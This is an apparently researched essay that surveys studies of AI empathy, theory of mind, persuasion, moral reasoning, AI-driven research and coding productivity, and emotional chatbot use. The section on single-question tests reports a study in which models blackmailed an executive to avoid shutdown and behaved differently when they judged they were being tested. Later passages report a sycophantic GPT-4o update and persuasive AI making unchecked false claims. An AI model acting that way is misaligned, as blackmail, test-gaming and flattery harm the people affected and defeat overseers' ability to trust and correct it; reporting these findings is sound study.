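GECo Regulation is an odd test for a machine because test-takers say how they would deal with their own irritation or worry. A person's answer is at least some evidence of how they behave when irritated, but a model's answer shows only that it can identify a good strategy, whether or not it has emotions to regulate.

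The human comparison group consisted mainly of undergraduates, with some university staff and online workers, so the tests don't show how the models compare with experienced counsellors. Several models would rank well above the average student, but a threshold definition of superintelligence requires much more.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, which 467 people took alongside the originals. The average scores were 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, but they were this close partly because differences between individual tests cancelled out. People scored 93% on ChatGPT-4's version of STEM and 69% on the original, but only 47% on its version of GEMOK-Blends, compared with 68% on the original. ChatGPT-4 could write plausible emotional situations, but it didn't reliably match the difficulty of the original tests.

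### Ratings of empathy

In studies of rated empathy, models write replies themselves instead of choosing from written options, as they do in multiple-choice tests, and they usually do well. One early comparison used 195 medical questions from an online forum. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports that health professionals preferred ChatGPT 3.5's reply to the doctor's in 78.6% of evaluations. ChatGPT's replies were much longer, which may have made them seem more caring.

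*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes four experiments with 556 participants. Readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, even when trained crisis responders wrote the human replies and readers knew which replies came from AI.

The size of the AI's lead depends heavily on who writes the human replies. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine events such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. In the first experiment, five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and participants rated ChatGPT-4o's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the third experiment, the human replies came from crisis responders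 and from members of the public whose replies had already scored well, and the AI's lead was only about 0.2 points. The situations and the AI replies also differed between the two experiments, so the comparison is rough, but much of the AI's advantage seems to be over people who aren't especially good at writing empathetic replies.

Participants in these experiments could also choose whether a person or an AI would reply. They chose a person 57% to 62% of the time, despite rating the AI's replies higher.

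Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, separated the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of its stated source. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by AI. The researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants and several language models, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. Even a suspicion that the supposed human had used AI lowered the ratings.

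According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the researchers had the AI emphasise understanding, shared feeling or concern in its replies. Replies that emphasised understanding were rated nearly the same whether they were labelled as human or AI, but the others were rated higher when people thought a human had written them. Participants apparently accepted that a machine could understand them, but not that it could share their feelings or care.

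These findings are largely compatible, because AI replies can start with an advantage and lose some of it when people see them labelled as AI. The unlabelled comparison is more relevant to a definition of superintelligence, since the label doesn't change the system's skill. Somebody choosing a support service will find the labelled comparison more useful, because users will normally know what they are talking to.

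Neither comparison shows that a reply was good for the person who received it. A warm message that supports someone's decision to stop taking their medication could get an excellent rating. *Calibrating trust* describes a systematic review of 15 studies comparing AI with health professionals, whose pooled results favoured AI. But most of the studies used only text, many asked third parties instead of patients, and many used unvalidated rating scales. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* notes that the conversations in Rubin and colleagues' studies were brief. Ratings of a single reply can't reveal the risks that people face when they confide in a chatbot every evening for months.

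### Tests of understanding other minds

Comforting somebody often depends on working out what they know and believe. Psychologists call this ability **theory of mind**, and their standard test of it is the false-belief task. In one version, Sam finds a closed, opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A test-taker who understands Sam's point of view will say Sam expects chocolate, even though the test-taker knows the bag contains popcorn.

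Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, published the best-known positive results in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character knew the truth, and a model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

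Under this scoring, if errors were independent, a model that answered each version correctly 90% of the time would solve only 43% of the tasks (0.9^8). GPT-4's 75% would correspond to about 96% accuracy on each version.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with adults on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better than them at recognising irony, but it did poorly at recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact. It scored low because it tended to reply that the story didn't give enough information to tell whether the speaker knew. When the researchers asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, it did well.

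Small changes to a test can also make a model fail it. In *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to Theory-of-Mind tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made the bag of popcorn transparent. The label still said "chocolate", but the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the standard version, still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. It seemed to be following the usual plot of such stories instead of working out what she could see.

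Ullman argues that failures like this should count for more than a high average score. If a calculator got 95% of additions right but gave 5 as the answer to 2 + 2, nobody would say that it understood addition. A defender of the models can reply that people also misread trick questions, and that one mistake doesn't show that they lack a theory of mind. This reply works better against the claim that a model has *no* theory of mind than against the claim that its theory of mind is unreliable. Anyone who wants to put a model in charge of patients or employees needs to know how it handles unusual cases, because real people don't always behave in typical ways.

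Some evidence suggests that language models do more than match words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The probes could detect what a character believed and, separately, what was true in the story. When the researchers altered the activity the probes had used, the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks changed. The models were therefore using a representation of the character's belief, though they may not use it whenever they should.

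Gu, Tafjord and colleagues showed this gap in *SimpleToM* (2024). In one story, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. GPT-4o was good at saying that she didn't know about the mould. It was much worse at predicting that she would pay for the crisps, and worse still at judging whether doing so was reasonable. A model could pass the standard tests and still fail to use its inferences about other people when deciding what to do.

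Researchers continued to report failures in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October, reports that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but simple changes still disrupt their performance. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tests behaviour instead of stated answers and finds specific weaknesses in how models represent their own minds. Other results suggest improvement. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are more sensitive to what a character could have known. The transparent-bag failures come from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how often GPT-6 Astra would make the same mistake.

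### Persuasion trials

A system that understood people well might also be good at changing their minds. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI could out-persuade experts. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, for a median of 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for the policy. The partner was either a person or one of six models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. Afterwards they rated the policy again, and the researchers subtracted the change among people who had chatted about something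 non-political.

| Partner | Average shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement after this coaching was small enough to be due to chance.

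The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like an advantage in speed than in quality. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across all the groups, partners who made more claims were more persuasive.

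Emotional skill seems to have mattered less. Most human persuaders said they relied more on stories, listening or the other person's values than on facts, but their conversations were no more persuasive than those based on information. The trial is therefore weaker evidence of emotional judgement than the headline result suggests.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for years, although these canvassers had to canvass strangers by text.

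Most of the effects didn't last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI were no longer detectably more generous after about four and a half months.

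These trials measure influence, which a system can have without good judgement. The researchers assigned the position that the AI argued for. A wise adviser might have told the participant that the policy was a bad idea, and would have scored very badly. The same models would presumably have argued for the opposite position if the researchers had assigned it, although the two positions couldn't both be right.

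Accuracy didn't help much either. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner had made things up. An AI that is very good at changing minds could therefore mislead many people without their noticing.

### Comparisons of moral advice

Tests of ethics have often relied on people's preferences too. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. A Moral Turing Test restricts the conversation to ethics. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues modified it in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), as follows:

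1. They collected explanations of why certain acts were or weren't wrong. University students wrote one set, and GPT-4 wrote the other.
2. They showed pairs of explanations to a representative sample of 299 American adults, without mentioning AI.
3. The participants rated each explanation on qualities such as intelligence, trustworthiness and virtue.
4. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, and asked participants to say which.

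Participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher than the human ones on almost every quality. They also identified the computer more often than chance, so GPT-4 failed the test in Turing's sense. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized its answers because they were better than people expected from a person. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is old and the human baseline was students.

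Danica Dillion and colleagues chose a much more demanding baseline in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). In their first study, 501 Americans rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of a representative sample of Americans. Their second study used 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. GPT-4o answered the same letters, and 900 participants rated its advice, on average, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

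This result shows that GPT-4o can write moral advice that the public likes at least as much as a well-known philosopher's, but not that the advice was right. Patients with colds may likewise prefer a doctor who prescribes antibiotics, although antibiotics don't work against colds. Researchers can find out whether a treatment works by checking who recovers, but they have no similar check when Appiah and GPT-4o disagree about whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair.

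Readers may also respond to qualities that have little to do with morality, such as a clear structure or a considerate tone. Language models are especially likely to do well on these because developers train them on human ratings. A model trained on many thousands of such ratings should do well on a test of readers' preferences.

Preference tests provide some evidence. If most readers had found GPT-4o's advice monstrous, we would have had good reason to distrust it. Careful readers can spot an ignored consequence or a contradiction, even if they couldn't have written the advice themselves. But the persuasion trials suggest that people are poor at spotting false claims in a fluent argument. They may also act on bad moral advice, although *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that this deference has limits.

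### Answers that change with the wording

Researchers can test whether a system's moral judgements are consistent without deciding which ones are right. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder did this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They gave moral dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-Instruct and compared the answers with those of representative samples of Americans.

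An invented dilemma shows what they were looking for. A teacher discovers that a colleague has raised a struggling pupil's exam marks. Reporting him would end his career, and keeping quiet would be unfair to the other pupils. The teacher could ask for advice in two ways:

| Question | Meaning of "yes" | Meaning of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Should I report him? | Report him | Keep quiet |
| Should I keep quiet? | Keep quiet | Report him |

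The two questions describe the same facts, so a consistent adviser who says "no" to one should say "yes" to the other. Most of the models in the study tended to say "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. The human participants didn't have this bias.

The models also had a stronger **omission bias** than people, meaning that they favoured doing nothing over acting. The two biases are different and can occur together. Suppose a model says "no" to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 40% of the time. It recommends keeping quiet in 90% of cases with the first wording and in 60% with the second. The 30-point difference is due to the wording, but the model also leans towards keeping quiet, which it recommends 75% of the time on average.

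That lean could reflect a moral view that a career matters more than an exam, rather than a bias towards inaction. Testers can distinguish the two by changing what happens by default. Suppose the school's software will report the colleague automatically unless the teacher intervenes, so that doing nothing ends his career. A model that gives his career priority should recommend intervening, while a model that favours inaction will advise the teacher to do nothing.

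The biases appeared in everyday dilemmas that the researchers adapted from Reddit posts, as well as in philosophers' examples. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and traced the biases to the training that turns a basic language model into a chatbot. This makes sense, because developers reward chatbots for caution, and "no" often looks like the cautious answer. Different training might remove the biases, and the results don't show whether models from late 2026 still have them.

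However, the models were more altruistic than the human participants in problems where someone could benefit by taking more than their share of a common resource. They seem to have had some reasonable moral tendencies but to have been too sensitive to the wording of the question.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Preference tests miss what Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities call **moral competence**. Their paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, defines **moral performance** as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing such outputs because of morally relevant considerations.

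A hospital might ask a model to rank patients for an organ transplant. The model could produce an acceptable ranking by copying the pattern of similar cases in its training data, or by recognising that urgency and likely benefit matter. The two methods may give identical answers on a familiar case, but only the second has a good chance of working on an unusual one. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works, quotes the paper's claim that competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

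Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing for competence:

- The **facsimile problem** is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning it has read instead of reasoning about the case. The words can look the same either way.
- Moral questions have many dimensions. Whether a lie is wrong may depend on who is lying, to whom, and what happens otherwise, so one extra fact can reverse the right answer.
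- Moral standards differ among cultures and professions. A model that serves people around the world may need to recognise several acceptable answers without accepting every answer.

To address the first difficulty, they propose unusual cases that resemble familiar ones but are unlikely to appear in training data. In one, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son and the son's partner can have a child. Someone might reasonably worry about a child whose grandfather is also his biological father, but objecting on grounds of incest would be a mistake because the case only superficially resembles incest. A model that made this objection would probably be matching patterns.

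Testers can also change one detail at a time. In the transplant example, a competent system should keep the same ranking if a patient's surname is replaced, but it should probably change the ranking if it learns that she will die within a week. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested reacted to wording that made no moral difference. GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake when it overlooked the transparent bag, although that was a test of beliefs and not of ethics.

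Competence in this sense doesn't require consciousness. People have it imperfectly too. A judge, for example, may give harsher sentences when she is tired. A fair comparison would therefore apply the same changes to experienced professionals and count how often each side goes wrong. The definition also doesn't settle who decides which considerations are relevant. Everyone can agree that a surname shouldn't count, but people disagree about whether a patient's age should.

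In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly object that most existing tests check whether models match human judgements. The same research group had taken a different approach in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), scoring six leading models, ordinary people and professional philosophers on the steps of moral reasoning, such as identifying the relevant facts, weighing them, and recognising when they needed more information.

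The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard short dilemmas. When the researchers wrote longer scenarios that hid the important facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than the ordinary people. Standard dilemmas don't test whether someone can pick out the facts that matter, because the irrelevant ones have already been removed. In real life, someone whose mother is showing early signs of dementia has to notice for herself that a pile of unopened bills raises a moral question about who should control the money.

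*MoReBench* (2025) tests the reasoning behind answers on a larger scale, with 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria that experts wrote for judging that reasoning. A model might gain credit for considering a particular person's interests or lose credit for recommending something dangerous. The scoring doesn't require a single right answer, so two models can reach opposite conclusions and both score well. In some scenarios the model advises a person, and in others it makes the decision itself.

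Models' scores in mathematics, programming and science didn't predict their scores on *MoReBench*, and larger models weren't reliably better. This is evidence against expecting ethical judgement to improve automatically as models get better at other things. The models handled some ethical theories, including Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which says to maximise total happiness, and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty, better than others. A good score depends on the experts' list of what matters, so *MoReBench* measures agreement with experts about reasoning instead of agreement with the public about conclusions. That seems an improvement, though the test would penalise a system that had noticed something the experts had missed.

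### What a single question cannot test

Nearly all these tests ask a model one question and score the answer. An autonomous system would have to do much more. For example, an agent that manages flats for a landlord might be told to collect overdue rent, and among 300 messages there might be one from a tenant who mentions that she has been in hospital. Without being asked, the agent has to notice that starting eviction proceedings might be unethical, find out how ill she is, decide whether to wait or consult the landlord, and remember the decision next month. A test that begins "A tenant is in hospital. Should the landlord evict her?" doesn't measure whether the agent would have noticed the problem itself.

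A single question is also a poor test of reliability. An agent that made acceptable decisions 99% of the time would still make about 100 unacceptable ones in 10,000 tenancies. A human manager with a strange prejudice affects the tenants of one building, but copies of a model share the same weights, so a bias towards "no" would affect every building they manage.

A model also may not act on the answers it gives to ethical questions. In Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a model handled email at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Several of the 16 models in the study acknowledged in their reasoning that what they were about to do was unethical, and did it anyway. Their moral knowledge didn't determine their behaviour,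 which is the possibility the orthogonality thesis describes.

The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and Claude Opus 4 dates from May 2025, so 96% isn't an estimate of how often current agents would blackmail anyone. But no score on a written ethics test would have predicted the blackmail, because Claude Opus 4 would surely have said that blackmail was wrong if asked.

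Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In another version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. An ethics question with a neat dilemma and two options is very easy to recognise as a test.

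## What systems in use show about the three capabilities

Records of AI systems at work cover much of what tests leave out, such as company jobs that can take an agent days and mistakes that cost somebody money. Real work also continues to supply hard problems after AI systems have mastered a benchmark. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that tests meant to challenge AI for years now stay difficult for only months.

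Rare failures also become easier to find when a system has many users. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations. A test with 500 conversations has about a 5% chance of catching a case, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 10,000 cases daily.

Records of use are much weaker evidence about causes. A programmer who starts using AI may also have started an easier project that month, and nobody can see how she would have done without AI. The companies selling the product are usually best placed to measure its use, and they choose which figures to publish.

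Some measurements of AI products rely on the product's own assessment. Anthropic (2026) based its Economic Index on answers Claude gave about transcripts of its own conversations, including how successful it had been. A model that misses a mistake while doing a task may miss it again when checking its work. The results agreed with METR's time horizon in one respect, as Claude's success rate was lower on tasks that would take a person longer.

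### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where it "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

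Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, which could inflate the figure. Agents tend to leave fuller written records than people do, so the ratings may miss important ideas that people came up with in conversation. But a constant bias would have inflated February's figure too, so it can't easily explain such a steep rise. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. They could check a sample of the ratings.

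The index also depends partly on how much unsupervised work managers allow. If they decide to check an agent's work at the end of a task instead of at every step, its rating could rise from AL3 to AL4 without any change in the model.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI doing a high share of the work doesn't establish recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has looked for a sustained doubling in its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI, and hasn't found one.

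The two findings are consistent, because even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real speedup could be larger, since Claude also helps with the work it doesn't lead.

### Two research projects run by agents

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined what happens when an agent leads a whole project. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the tabular data given to a model has changed in character.

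Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. Nobody had published the answer, so the agent couldn't look it up. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. This went much better than expected, since nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

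The two papers were poor, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas resembled the researchers' own, but the agents abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

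The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, but the feedback didn't fix the papers. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have meant automatic rejection.

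Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. More importantly, no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, and the original teams had worked for months. The agents fell well short of a leading conference's standard, but a typical doctoral student might also have fallen short.

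Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better. Still, the failures are consistent with METR's report that its staff found none of the models' designs for AI evaluations useful. In both cases, the models could do the technical work but were bad at deciding what was worth doing. Much of the work that Claude leads at Anthropic is presumably better defined than these tasks.

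### How strong the feedback would have to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates what it would take to reach **self-sustaining acceleration**, which it defines as AI progress that keeps accelerating without growth in the number of researchers or the supply of chips. The paper treats this as separate from automation, because even if AI did all the research, progress could slow as good ideas became harder to find.

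They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The loop has three links:

1. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips. Tripling their efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.
2. A more capable model makes AI research more productive, by some percentage for each point.
3. More productive research finds better algorithms. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled annually.

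If researchers must triple their effort to triple efficiency again, the loop sustains itself only when those 7 points make research about three times as productive, a gain of roughly 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), so 7 points would make research only about 1.8 times as productive.

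The fourfold figure is probably too high, because programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point.

But an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, it would average about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They want companies to publish better data, such as how much computing power the companies use to run AI for research. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but didn't say what the share was.

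Crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a benchmark, from the broad ones that most work needs. AI could rapidly get better at improving its own benchmark scores while remaining mediocre at negotiation or medicine. They also say that narrow progress could spread if a system that was very good at AI research discovered how to make models learn efficiently after release, which would supply the continual learning that current models lack.

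In both the companies' records and the laboratory experiments, AI improves the tools that people use to build AI, sometimes by a lot. But nobody has shown that each gain is large enough to sustain further gains without more people and chips.

### Shares of company code

Companies often describe AI's progress in coding by the share of their code it writes. The best-known figure is Anthropic's, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed.

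Google's own researchers had reported a much higher figure that June. By their count, which ignored pasted text, AI supplied half of the characters in the company's code. The two figures presumably differ because they measured different things, and a company can choose which count to report.

The share also depends heavily on where people look. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in open-source AI projects. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main program. The 17% figure is a minimum, since plenty of AI-written code carries no trace of AI use.

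Even if counted accurately, the share of lines an AI writes is a poor measure of its skill, because lines vary widely in difficulty. A programmer may spend a day finding the one line that makes a payment system fail, while an agent produces 500 lines of routine tests in a few minutes. Measured by lines, the agent has done 99.8% of the work. A person may also reject three of the AI's attempts before accepting a fourth, and the accepted lines still count as the AI's.

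People may still be writing a lot of code even when AI writes a high share of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the 20% written by people would still be about 1.6 times as many as each engineer merged in total in 2024.

A finished project is better evidence. Bun is a program for running JavaScript code, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. Its programmers had written it mostly in the programming language Zig, and porting it to Rust with AI agents took 11 days. Rewriting a program of that size by hand would normally take far longer.

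However, a port suits AI unusually well because the old program specifies exactly what the new one must do, and its tests can check each piece. Lifland and Jurkovic's later steps towards a superhuman coder have no such specification or tests. The Bun port therefore shows that agents can do a very large job when somebody has already decided what the result should be, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have designed Bun.

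### From more code to more software

Two studies examine what happens after AI writes the code. The first, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month.

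The company reached the target after ten months. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose about 12% when developers started using the tools and rose further as they kept using them.

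The developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so the estimate of 1.46 is less reliable than a result from a randomised trial. Some of the other statistical methods gave a smaller effect. The company also paid for unlimited use, so the gain is more likely to be near the top of what companies can expect than typical.

He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target could have encouraged people to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was much larger in the company's newer code than in code from before 2022, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed developers down, also involved established projects that they knew well.

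Human reviewers had trouble keeping up. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on a smaller share of the changes. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't increase. This is reassuring, but the reversal rate wouldn't reveal code that worked but was hard to maintain.

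Anthropic also says human review has become its bottleneck. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams adopt AI review because they have too many pull requests, but the study doesn't support the idea that AI review removes the strain. Of the developers surveyed, 89% checked whether the AI's comments on a change were valid, which also takes time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found less human review where AI wrote more of the code. The gap between AI and other pull requests disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted, so a few very prolific people may account for most of it.

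The second study covers a later stage of the work, finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many apparent non-users were using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

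| Output per developer | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At 0, extra code would be useless without extra human effort.

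A simplified version has a single stage that combines code and human review, with equal weight on each and an elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%. To raise output further, AI would have to take over some of the reviewing and deciding as well.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen on any of the four. Many of these apps may be bad, or people may need more time to find the good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations and don't include software that companies write for their own use.

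The contests and benchmarks suggested that AI is excellent at producing code to a clear specification, and these studies support that result, since developers who use AI produce far more code. But like METR's trials, the studies measure people and AI working together, so they don't show whether AI programs better than people. They also show that writing code was a smaller part of making software than the popular definition of superintelligence suggests.

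### Emotional use of chatbots

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT in March 2025. To protect users' privacy, one study used software instead of human readers to search nearly 40 million interactions for signs of emotion. Emotional conversations were rare, and a small group of heavy users accounted for many of them.

In the other study, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people.

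The random assignment doesn't establish what caused that last result, because participants chose how long to talk. Loneliness may have led to the long conversations or resulted from them. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the heavy users would have been better off not using one.

OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, was a clearer failure. It made the model flatter users excessively and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

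OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

As in the studies of rated empathy, popularity was a poor guide to quality. Training a model on users' ratings can make it both more popular and a worse adviser. Tests before release did not detect the problem, but it became apparent within days of public use.

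In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates don't show that the chatbot caused their distress, since any group of that size includes many people who are unwell.

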